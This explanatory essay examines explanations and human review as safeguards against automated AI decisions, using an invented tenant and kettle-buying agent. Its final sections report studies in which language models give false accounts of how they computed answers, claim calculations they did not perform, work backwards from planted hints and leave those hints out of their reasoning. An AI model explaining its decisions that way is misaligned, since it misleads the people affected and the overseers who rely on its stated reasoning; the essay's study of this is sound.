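# Explanation and human re-decision as safeguards against automated AI decisions

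## Automated decisions about individuals and the two safeguards

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person or business without meaningful human involvement. A bank's software may turn down a loan, an employer's may screen out a job application, and since 2026 consumers have been able to let software choose and pay for some of their purchases. People disadvantaged by such a decision are commonly offered two safeguards: an explanation of the decision and a right to have a human reconsider the case.

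The most important words in that definition are "no meaningful human part". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses nearly the same words in its draft guidance. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) adds a second condition, that the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Many small decisions, such as the choice of a kettle, don't meet this legal condition but are still automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, that many who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it.

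### Scorecards and generative models

For decades the typical automated decision came from a scorecard, a list of criteria with fixed weights. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, publishes an unusually plain one. Its new score is the sum of the points a consumer gets on twelve criteria, and runs from 100 to 999. PwC Legal notes that a consumer with no record of payment disruptions gets 264 points for that criterion. SCHUFA promises that people will be able to work out their score from their own data. The explanation of the score is the calculation itself, and anyone who repeats it gets the same answer, although this doesn't make the score fair or even accurate.

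A generative model produces text or actions piece by piece from learned probabilities. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are the best known. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

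The software then draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the draw as a weighted random choice. The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose a letter to an applicant so far reads "we have decided to", and only two next tokens matter: "accept", with $z = 0.4$, and "refuse", with $z = 0$. The applicant is accepted about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 69% of the time at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero.

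Few real decisions depend on a single draw like this. Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and each token drawn there becomes part of the input for the next. An early draw can therefore change everything after it, including the verdict.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, because the software then always picks the most likely token. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites reports that tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change which token is chosen, with effects that grow as the text continues. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar, finds the remaining variation in the few items where two options are nearly tied. In decisions about people, those would be the borderline cases, which are presumably also the ones where someone asks for a review. Some reasoning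 models do not accept a temperature of zero.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, rated the same 572 CVs seven times with identical instructions. The verdicts on single CVs were fairly steady: 1.7% of Sol's "fit" or "not fit" labels, and 5.6% of Luna's, differed from the label that the CV usually got. Shortlists varied a good deal more. Of the five CVs with the best average score in each pool, an average of 18% dropped out of the top five in a given run with Sol, and 30% with Luna. Two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, showed 3% and zero on the same test. Part of the language models' variation comes from ties at the cut-off, because their scores were coarser.

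The language models in the experiment picked a level on each of seven fixed criteria rather than writing free-form verdicts, and a fixed formula added up the scores. So a firm that has a language model fill in a scorecard does not get the repeatability of an ordinary scorecard.

The other difference is in the inputs. A scorecard uses only the inputs on its list, while a language model processes whatever text it gets, including the spelling. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a model approved a loan application in flawless English from a person with a credit score of 584, but rejected it when the same financial details came with frequent grammatical errors. The rerun figures above suggest that a single pair of outputs like this is weak evidence. Repeated tests provide stronger evidence. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*,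 Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applications for a $1,500-a-month flat, ten times per profile, with income, credit score and landlords' references held constant. An undergraduate degree raised the rating by an average of 1.22 points out of 100. An effect of that size can change the outcome for an applicant at the cutoff, but will rarely matter to one far from it.

### What an agent adds

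An AI agent is a generative model that uses tools to carry out a task. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four British regulators, distinguishes agents from assistants. An assistant may look things up and answer, whereas an agent uses what it retrieves in a loop of planning and acting to complete a task of several steps. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent making a payment on the user's behalf.

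A separate ICO report on agentic AI describes a shopping agent that searches the web for options, taking into account the budget and preferences in the user's prompt. Once it has chosen a product, and if it has permission, it arranges payment and fits the delivery into the user's diary. When the agent is built around a language model, its search query, its choice of which pages to open and its final pick are all generated text. The draws described above therefore affect which products the agent compares as well as which one it picks. The ICO warns that working out why an agent acted as it did may take an intensive investigation of its logs.

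Agents that pay are new, and people do not use them much yet. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a means of payment for agents that requires a security check for every purchase. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with something like a fingerprint, and that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance within set limits. In a Visa test reported by Wahba (2026) in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 22 agents each made 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, compared with the $40 billion in total payments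 it handled over the same days a year earlier, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*.

### A tenant and a kettle

In the first of two invented cases, a tenant applies for a one-bedroom flat. The letting firm gives a language model her application form, bank statements, landlord's reference and covering letter, and instructs it to accept or refuse. Her statements show one month with no rent payment. Her letter explains that the landlord was changing banks and that she paid double the next month. The model's output ends in a refusal, the firm's software emails it to her, and nobody at the firm has read the file.

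Parts of this already happen. The University of Sydney's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026) reports that 57 rental technology products were on the Australian market in early 2025, and that they are increasingly used to vet and score applicants by criteria their operators rarely disclose. In England, by contrast, Letting Agent Today's *Letting agents very wary of AI* (2025) covers a small survey of 132 letting agents, 53% of whom neither used AI nor intended to. The Housing Studies Association's *The rise of algorithmic tenant referencing in England's private rented sector* describes services that combine human and algorithmic judgement, and landlords who often override the recommendation. Unlike many English firms, the invented firm has removed the person from the decision.

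The model produced the refusal, but the firm chose to use the model, wrote the instruction and sent the result without anyone reading it. The DRCF is clear that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. The tenant is the one affected by the refusal and the one with a reason to ask for a human to reconsider it. That person would be a member of the firm's staff, who has the file and can offer her the flat if the firm has not already let it to somebody else.

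In the second case, a man tells his agent to "buy a good kettle". He has already approved any purchase up to £60. The agent searches, opens some pages, compares a handful of kettles and narrows the choice to two, brand A from a large retailer and brand B from a sole trader with a small website. It buys brand A.

It is harder here to say who decided. The buyer gave the instruction, but "good" left nearly all the criteria open. The company that provides the agent trained or configured the model that filled them in. The buyer has his kettle and may be content with it. The sole trader has lost a sale and almost certainly does not know it, because even if she can see the agent's visit, it looks like any other visit that didn't end in a sale. Sellers already feel some of this loss of contact. In Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), Koen Pauwels,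 a marketing professor, says that purchases by assistants make it much more complicated for brands and retailers to influence a choice.

If the sole trader did find out, the obvious person to ask for a new decision would be the buyer. He could look at both kettles and send one back, but she doesn't know who he is. The agent's provider could examine the logs, but it shouldn't decide which kettle he owns. A current approval step would help her less than it seems to, because the buyer would see the kettle in the basket, the total and the card, and could approve all three without learning that brand B existed.

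The tenant and the man with the kettle are both customers. A customer is the person a business decides about or an agent buys for. The letting firm and the sole trader are suppliers, businesses that sell or provide something. In the tenant's case, as one might expect, the customer asks for a human and the supplier has to find one, but in the kettle case the supplier has the grievance and the customer has the power to decide again. The man and the trader could also swap roles. Had he bought brand B, and had her own software then refused him a refund, he would be asking for a human and she would be reconsidering the decision. Whether the law gives each of them a right to ask is a separate question, and the answer differs between them.

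### The two safeguards and the question between them

An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. In human re-decision, a person decides the case again at the request of someone affected and can replace the automated outcome. European law contains versions of both safeguards (Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*).

With a scorecard, the two safeguards work well together. The explanation identifies the criterion that lost the applicant points, she shows that the entry is wrong, and the human reviewer knows which entry to check. Douglas thinks this fails for language models, because the available methods only approximate how the model got from input to output, and an approximation is too weak a basis for identifying or overturning an unfair decision. Sampling adds another difficulty, because if the same file would have been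 accepted on another run, any true explanation of the refusal must include chance, which the applicant cannot correct.

Sophia Maalsen, who led the Australian research, holds that a lack of transparency leaves renters unable to challenge decisions or correct errors. On that view, a second decision by a human is worth little if nobody can explain the first. Yet the member of staff who opens the tenant's file may not need the model's reasons. She can read the bank statements, see the missing month, read the letter that accounts for it, and decide for herself. The man with the kettle has no comparable file, only the kettle and an instruction with one adjective, and he has no list of the options the agent passed over.

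## What counts as an explanation, for people and for machines

If the tenant asks the letting firm why it refused her, the firm could give at least five truthful answers, each about something different. People call all of these answers explanations, but what she can do next depends on which one she gets.

### Five kinds of explanation

A causal explanation is an account of what actually produced the refusal. The most detailed one would be no use to her. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem* that the only specific answer to how a model arrived at its output is its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and a large language model has billions of them. A useful causal explanation would identify the few factors that made the difference, such as the month with no rent payment or a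 spelling mistake in her covering letter. If the missing month caused the refusal and her letter about the landlord's bank had no effect, she knows which point to argue. If her surname caused it, she may have grounds for a discrimination complaint.

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Vredenburgh (2022) distinguishes the reasons a person acted on from causes in general. If Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness caused the failure but was not a reason she acted on. Whether a language model acts on reasons at all is disputed, but the tenant can leave that question open because she needs the cause.

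A justification gives reasons in favour of the outcome, whether or not anybody had them in mind. The firm might write that a tenant who has missed one month's rent may miss another, and that the landlord relies on the income. She can dispute this on its merits, because she paid double the following month and her statements prove it. Justifications are easy to produce, and also easy to misuse, because nobody has to look inside the model to write one.

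A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In Lipton's example, a bank tells a refused customer that he would have got his mortgage with six lines of credit instead of four and no late payment for at least 18 months. The tenant might learn that the firm would have accepted her if her statements had shown rent in every month. She can't change when she paid, but she can ask her old landlord for a signed confirmation and put it at the front of her next application. One refusal usually has several true counterfactuals (a guarantor might also have been enough), so it matters which one the firm chooses to tell her. If the model draws its verdict at random, the firm can truthfully claim only that acceptance would have been more likely.

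The firm could also tell her the general rules its system uses to assess applications. This can be effective. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that looked for overpaid welfare by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. People with seasonal work got debt notices for fortnights in which they had earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct the mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

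Rules can also mislead someone about her own case. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, show this with a simple scoring rule:

$$y_i = \sum_k \beta_k x_{i,k}$$

Here $x_{i,k}$ is applicant $i$'s value on characteristic $k$, rescaled so that the average is zero, and $\beta_k$ is the weight the system gives to that characteristic. A general explanation lists the largest weights, and a specific one lists the largest products $\beta_k x_{i,k}$. Suppose income has a weight of 3 and rent history a weight of 1. The tenant's income is average, so it adds $3 \times 0 = 0$ to her score. Her rent history is two units below average, so it adds $1 \times (-2) = -2$. A firm that told her income matters most would be describing its rules correctly, but she would look for a better-paid job even though it was her rent history that lowered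 her score. The invented firm can't give her even this general explanation, because the only rule it wrote down was an instruction to accept or refuse.

The last kind of answer is the record of inputs and steps: which documents the software passed to the model, which version of the model it used, what the instruction was, and whether anyone read the result. She might discover from the record that the second page of her bank statement never uploaded. That alone would justify a new decision, and she could argue for one without knowing how the model works. If all the pages arrived, the record would not help her.

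Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, divides explainability differently, into process, data, design, model and rationale. Process and data explainability together amount to the record, and model explainability is the full causal account. Design explainability covers the model's purpose, training and main features. Rationale explainability means identifying the main factors behind a decision, which Debevoise says American credit law requires when a lender refuses a mortgage. "Main factors" can mean either the factors that influenced the system's decision or the ones a sensible lender would cite, and someone drafting a refusal letter can switch from one meaning to the other without noticing.

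### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that caused the decision, and plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader. Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson to accept a diagnosis when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. They also note that an explanation of a wrong decision can be faithful. If the model misread a date and the firm tells the tenant so, the explanation is embarrassing for the firm but very useful to her.

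*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a model's chain of thought to be faithful. The conditions also make sense for explanations of any decision.

Causal relevance requires that each stated step matters to the result. A step fails this test if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence requires that the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning rather than from something else. Barez and colleagues illustrate causal dependence with a question about a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm, into which someone has inserted a false line giving the sum of the sides as 32. A model may write out all the correct steps, then copy the 32 without mentioning the line it came from. Completeness requires the explanation to disclose every factor critical to the outcome, though not every computation. Soundness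 requires the reasoning to meet the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly, but a few lines later they describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. These claims are hard to reconcile. Suppose the model refused the tenant because it treated a long covering letter as a sign of dishonesty. An accurate explanation would be unsound, but it is the one she needs. It seems better to define faithfulness by the other three conditions, which are causal, and to treat soundness as a test of the decision.

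Three cases show how the conditions work. In the first, an applicant's income really is too low for the flat by the firm's own standard, but the model refuses him because of his spelling, and the firm's letter gives income as the reason. The model would still refuse him if his income were higher, so the stated reason has no causal relevance. Correct spelling would get him accepted, so the letter left out something the refusal depended on. The letter meets only the soundness condition, since by the firm's standard he should not have got the flat. He may well believe it, find a better job, apply again and get the same answer. Barez and colleagues see a similar danger in medicine, where a model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying similar cases and then explain it with textbook reasoning. That explanation helps a doctor check this diagnosis, but it could hide an error that the copying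 will cause with another patient.

Suppose the firm has twenty suitable applicants for one flat and draws a name from a hat. Telling the tenant that her name was not drawn is a faithful explanation, provided the firm also says how it decided whose names went into the hat. The explanation is also sound if a draw is an acceptable way to choose among equals. But it gives her nothing to correct or improve on, and she could check little more than whether her name was in the hat.

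When a language model samples its verdict, the result depends partly on chance, and nobody is told so. Suppose the model would refuse the tenant's file in 60 runs out of 100, but the same file with no month missing in only 10. The missing month then raised her chance of refusal from 10% to 60%, and a random draw determined the result. A complete explanation has to include both. Establishing how much the month mattered takes many runs, which is one reason Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

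Finally, suppose the tenant complains, and a member of staff reads her file and finds a remark in the landlord's reference about damage to the kitchen. The damage may be a good reason to refuse her, but it played no part in the original refusal, because the model gave the reference no weight. Citing it to explain that refusal would fail the tests of relevance and dependence. If the member of staff then refuses her again because of the damage, it may be a faithful explanation of that new decision. A justification becomes a causal claim only when somebody presents it as the cause of a decision, so the firm should make clear who made the decision that the damage explains, and when.

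### Why anyone might owe an explanation

People want explanations so that they can correct errors, plan, hold decision-makers to account and be treated with respect. These purposes call for different kinds of explanation. Establishing that people have a right to an explanation takes more argument than showing that they want one.

Vredenburgh's argument starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, adjust one's conduct to their rules, and hold them accountable for mistakes. On her account, an interest grounds a right if it is weighty, widespread and under threat, if the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burden the right imposes. She thinks a right to explanation passes this test in hierarchical institutions, public or private, that people cannot realistically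 avoid.

Vredenburgh thinks that for planning, people need the rules together with general causal knowledge, such as what kinds of behaviour tend to lead to repaid loans. For accountability, they need justifications. Her main case is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm arguably managed with evidence alone, since no employer explained anything to him, but Vredenburgh points out that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. A person who learns that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know what the employer took the score to indicate, or that it is a doubtful indicator of trustworthiness. Without the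 employer's reasons, she cannot tell that there is anything to contest.

Vredenburgh holds that accountability usually doesn't require the causal history of an individual decision, because knowing how decisions tend to be made is often enough. If she is right, a generative model's inability to explain a particular refusal is a less serious problem than it first appears. But the firm would still need rules to disclose, and it has none of its own if it leaves the criteria to the model.

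The most serious objection she considers is about the burden of providing useful explanations. A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to act on, most people could not understand a detailed one, and tailoring one to each person would place an intolerable burden on the decider. Her answer is to require only a high-level description of the rules and to give people free expert help in using it. She cites a welfare scheme in Indiana that automated its eligibility checks. Claimants who got a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker to call to find out which form or signature was missing. When a system's rules are too complex to describe accurately, she accepts rougher explanations if the system distributes benefits. She would prohibit a high-stakes system that distributes harms or entitlements if people have no chance to understand how to comply.

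Kim and Routledge start from consent instead. When a person lets a company process her data, her consent is based on some description of what the company will do with it. If the system keeps learning, no advance description can be specific enough, so the company is in effect asking her to trust it. The company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is the evidence that makes her trust reasonable. They derive two rights from this. Someone the system has harmed or wronged can demand a "remedial" explanation, and anyone whose data the company uses can ask for an "updating" one to decide whether to keep trusting it.

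Kim and Routledge's example of harm is the Apple Card. In 2019 Jamie Hansson got a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. They say she needed a specific explanation to find out who was responsible and what they had to put right. They add that a genuine apology includes an explanation, which is perhaps the clearest link between explanation and respect. Giving someone real reasons treats her as able to judge them. A merely plausible explanation is therefore a poor substitute even when it leaves her content, because the firm has managed her reaction and withheld the reasons.

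The consent argument's proponents partly concede that it gives the right much less support where nobody needs a person's consent. The tenant did hand over her bank statements, although someone who needs a home can't easily withhold them. The sole trader whose kettle lost the sale had no such relationship with the buyer. Vredenburgh's theory gives her little more support, since the buyer is not an institution and may prefer brand A for a bad reason or for none. But if most buyers came to use a few agents, small sellers could no more avoid them than tenants can avoid letting firms. She would then have a much stronger claim to learn at least the general rules from the company behind the agent.

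*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy article, rejects most versions of the right, arguing that an explanation is variously unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best means to the end. The claim that it is unnecessary has some force when the aim is to correct errors, since a tenant who gets the flat on review no longer needs to know why they were refused. It has less force when the aim is to plan, because a tenant who doesn't know what went wrong takes the same file to the next firm. As for better means, Lipton and his colleague Rayid Ghani both deny that explaining a single output can show whether a model is biased overall. Routledge agrees that companies should monitor their results for bias, but he doesn't accept this as a substitute for explanation. A refused borrower who asks why a similar person got the loan will not be satisfied to hear that the company makes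 adjustments as it goes along.

### The double-standard objection

All of this assumes that human decision-makers can do what people ask of machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect that the demand for explainable AI rests on an overestimate of how transparent humans are. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, without having to describe what happened in their neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues would require no more of a machine.

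Debevoise suggests that a loan officer who refuses an application may not know every factor in her decision, including whether her view of the economy played a part. Interviewers at a law firm may each give a different reason for hiring the same student. Debevoise concludes that a machine that scores CVs and can identify its two most important factors is about as explainable as a person. This comparison assumes that the machine can identify them correctly, but Debevoise's guide also warns that a language model's answer about why it gave an output almost certainly won't be accurate. The two factors would have to come from some other method.

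The psychological evidence against people's self-knowledge is nevertheless strong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers favoured the right-most pair, a kind of position effect also found in shopping agents, but explained their choice by the qualities of the stockings. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all of them denied it. The effect is visible only in the group, so some of those who denied it may have been right about themselves, but not all of them can have been.

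Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and their colleagues found that people often fail to notice when they are handed an option they rejected, and then give reasons for choosing it. Hall and Johansson call this choice blindness. In their first experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most of the switches went unnoticed, and people sometimes cited features that only the substituted face had. The researchers later set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, where shoppers compared two jams or smelled two teas. Each container held both varieties, so the experimenter could turn it over and offer the rejected variety as the chosen one. Shoppers again missed most of the switches and explained what they liked about the variety they had rejected.

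A shopper who praises the jam she turned down is giving a plausible explanation with no causal relevance. Barez and colleagues draw the same parallel between human rationalisation and the reasoning text of models, but caution that it does not make models like people. The experiments are limited to quick preferences with little at stake, and nobody had told the participants what a good jam should be like. A loan officer, by contrast, has a file and a written lending policy, but the experiments give no reason to think she has better access to her own mind.

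Barez and colleagues still think it reasonable to demand more of models than of people, for three reasons. First, people can check a human's account in critical matters against evidence such as official documents. Second, training can teach a model to write one thing while computing another, and people normally get no such training. Third, we may inspect a model's internal workings, while law and morality restrict how far anyone may inspect a human mind. However, a reviewer can also check a model's stated reasons against the same documents.

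Training separates machines from people less than it seems to, because people also learn early to give acceptable reasons in place of real ones. Machines can be inspected in ways that people cannot, but inspection requires access and expertise that a refused tenant does not have.

A better reply is that, even if people don't know what caused their decisions, a tenant can question a human decision-maker, the firm can bind her to stated criteria, and both can hold her responsible for the result. Her answers may only be more rationalisation, but each one commits her to something. If she says that one missed month is disqualifying, the tenant can ask why an applicant who missed two was accepted. The criteria limit the reasons she can give, and knowing that she may have to answer for a bad decision gives her a motive to reread the file.

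Some of this applies to machines. A firm can give a model written criteria, and it can run the same file through the model hundreds of times with one detail changed, which no loan officer would tolerate. Responsibility does not carry over, because sanctions cannot deter a model, but the firm remains answerable whether a person or a model decides. The advantage of a human decider is that she can take responsibility for a justification and change the outcome when it fails. That advantage disappears if the firm has no criteria, if nobody questions her, or if she has no authority to overrule the model.

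The reply also doesn't address hidden causes. A member of staff might refuse the tenant because of the tenant's accent, yet sincerely cite the missing month. The month is in the file and falls under the firm's criteria, and the staff member will defend it under questioning. Vredenburgh notes that American discrimination law deals with this problem by looking for statistical patterns across many decisions, since motives are opaque and a single discriminatory act often looks permissible. When a troubling pattern appears, the employer has to justify the practice, without anyone first having to establish the decider's motive.

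## Why a generative model's account of its own decision can be wrong

The simplest way for the letting firm to explain its refusal is to ask the model. The firm's software adds a question such as "why did you refuse this applicant?" to the text and runs the model again, and within seconds the model produces a fluent paragraph about the month with no rent. The paragraph may be correct, but the model generates it the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that it reflects what caused the refusal.

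### An explanation is a new output

The software drew the word "refuse" from probabilities that the model produced through many intermediate calculations, and the model keeps no record of those calculations in words. To answer the firm's question, the model processes the application file, the instruction, its own decision and the question, and calculates which tokens are likely to come next. After a refusal, the likely continuation is a set of reasons for refusing. In the earlier example, the model would refuse the same file in 60 runs out of 100. If the firm asked for an explanation in the other 40 runs, it would presumably get 40 sensible paragraphs about why the tenant was a good choice, none of which would attribute the result to a random draw.

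The cause of the refusal isn't necessarily lost. The model goes through the same file again and so repeats most of the calculations that led to the verdict, and some trace of what mattered could find its way into the explanation. For this to happen reliably, the model would need to have learned to describe its own calculations, and ordinary training gives it little reason to. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the usual objective for training a model on examples as

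$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and each pair $(x, y)$ in the training data $D$ is an input and its target output. A decision and its explanation are separate pairs in this sum, and no term compares them. An explanation that resembles the ones people write therefore scores well whether or not it matches how the model decides. Training by reward has the same problem, because it usually rewards one output at a time. Pres and colleagues conclude that developers who want a model's descriptions of itself to agree with its behaviour have to train for that agreement directly, by scoring related outputs together.

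### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known example of a mismatch between a model's account and its actual computation involves addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It found that the model runs two sets of calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

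The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the calculation for this prompt, they found the same two shortcuts as before.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums and to do them through different kinds of learning. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training data, where people usually describe carrying. It learned to do them because training kept adjusting its weights until the answers came out right, without specifying a method. Its reply is a good justification of 95, but it appears to be wrong as an explanation of what caused the model to produce that answer.

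"Appears" is needed here because the tracing method has limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those pictures showed only a small part of what the model was doing. They did check that the last-digit shortcut affects what the model writes. In a journal citation where the model had to work out a year from the same kind of addition, they replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998. Barez and colleagues treat cases like this one as omissions, in which the explanation is "lossy, not false". That seems generous, because "carried the 1" is a claim that a particular step took place, and nothing Lindsey and colleagues traced corresponds to it.

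A wrong account of how the model did the sum does no harm, because 95 is correct however the model got there. But the tenant disputes her result, and she wants to know how the model reached it so that she can find where it went wrong.

### Reasoning written before the answer

If the firm's model writes a chain of thought before its verdict, that text is a better candidate for an explanation than a paragraph written afterwards, because only the earlier text can affect the verdict.

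The same model's written reasoning can match its internal computation on one problem and not on another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports both outcomes for Claude. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and the researchers found it computing the square root of 64 internally, as the steps implied. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, Claude claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8, which it had picked because it led to 4. A reader of the solution would see an ordinary derivation from the problem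 to the answer.

Reasoning can also contribute to a decision and still leave out what drove it. Suppose the spelling in the tenant's covering letter makes the model more likely to open its reasoning with "There are some concerns about this applicant". That opening leads it to list concerns, so it cites the month with no rent and refuses her. The sentences about rent contributed to the refusal, and without them the model might have accepted her, but the reasoning never mentions the spelling that led to them.

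The tenant may not see the model's reasoning. Some providers show users only a summary, which is also generated and may omit or play down parts of the reasoning. She may still be able to learn from it which documents the model discussed, but it is a poor basis for deciding what the model left out.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't observe what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

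Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but their explanations never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it.

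Those models lacked the long reasoning that developers now train into models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models that have it, using six kinds of hint. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. After reward-based training taught models to exploit hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

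Two larger studies followed in 2026. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He asked each model 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, most of them commercial, and counted how often they mentioned a hint, whether or not they had followed it, so Mehta's rates can't be compared directly with the others.

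| Model | Test | Counted among | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | answers that followed the hint | about 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | answers that followed the hint | about 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | answers that followed the hint | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | answers that followed the hint | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | answers that followed the hint | 84.9% |
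| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | answers that followed the hint | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | answers that followed the hint | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mehta | all answers | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mehta | all answers | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Mehta | all answers | 2.0% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was nearly twice as high in Young's test as in Chen and colleagues'. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and he defined acknowledgement more broadly. The definition matters a great deal. For Young's main figures, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method accepted any telltale phrase and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. The average rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second. For hints in which a Stanford professor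 favoured an answer, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%, evidently because models mention the professor nearly every time, but often in passing. Any single percentage from this literature therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to count.

The kind of hint also affected how often models acknowledged it, while model size explained almost nothing. By the judge's count, models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Social pressure shows up in the reasoning less often than an invitation to break the rules, and a lettings file is more likely to contain social pressure. If somebody at the firm had typed "not sure about this one" at the top of the tenant's file, the remark would be much closer to the professor's opinion than to the stolen answer key,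 and it is the sort of influence that she should least expect to find in the reasoning.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. On a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. Another possibility is that the models omitted the hint because the prompt told them to select one answer, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question has little room to discuss it. Either way, a firm that discloses only the final answer withholds the more informative text.

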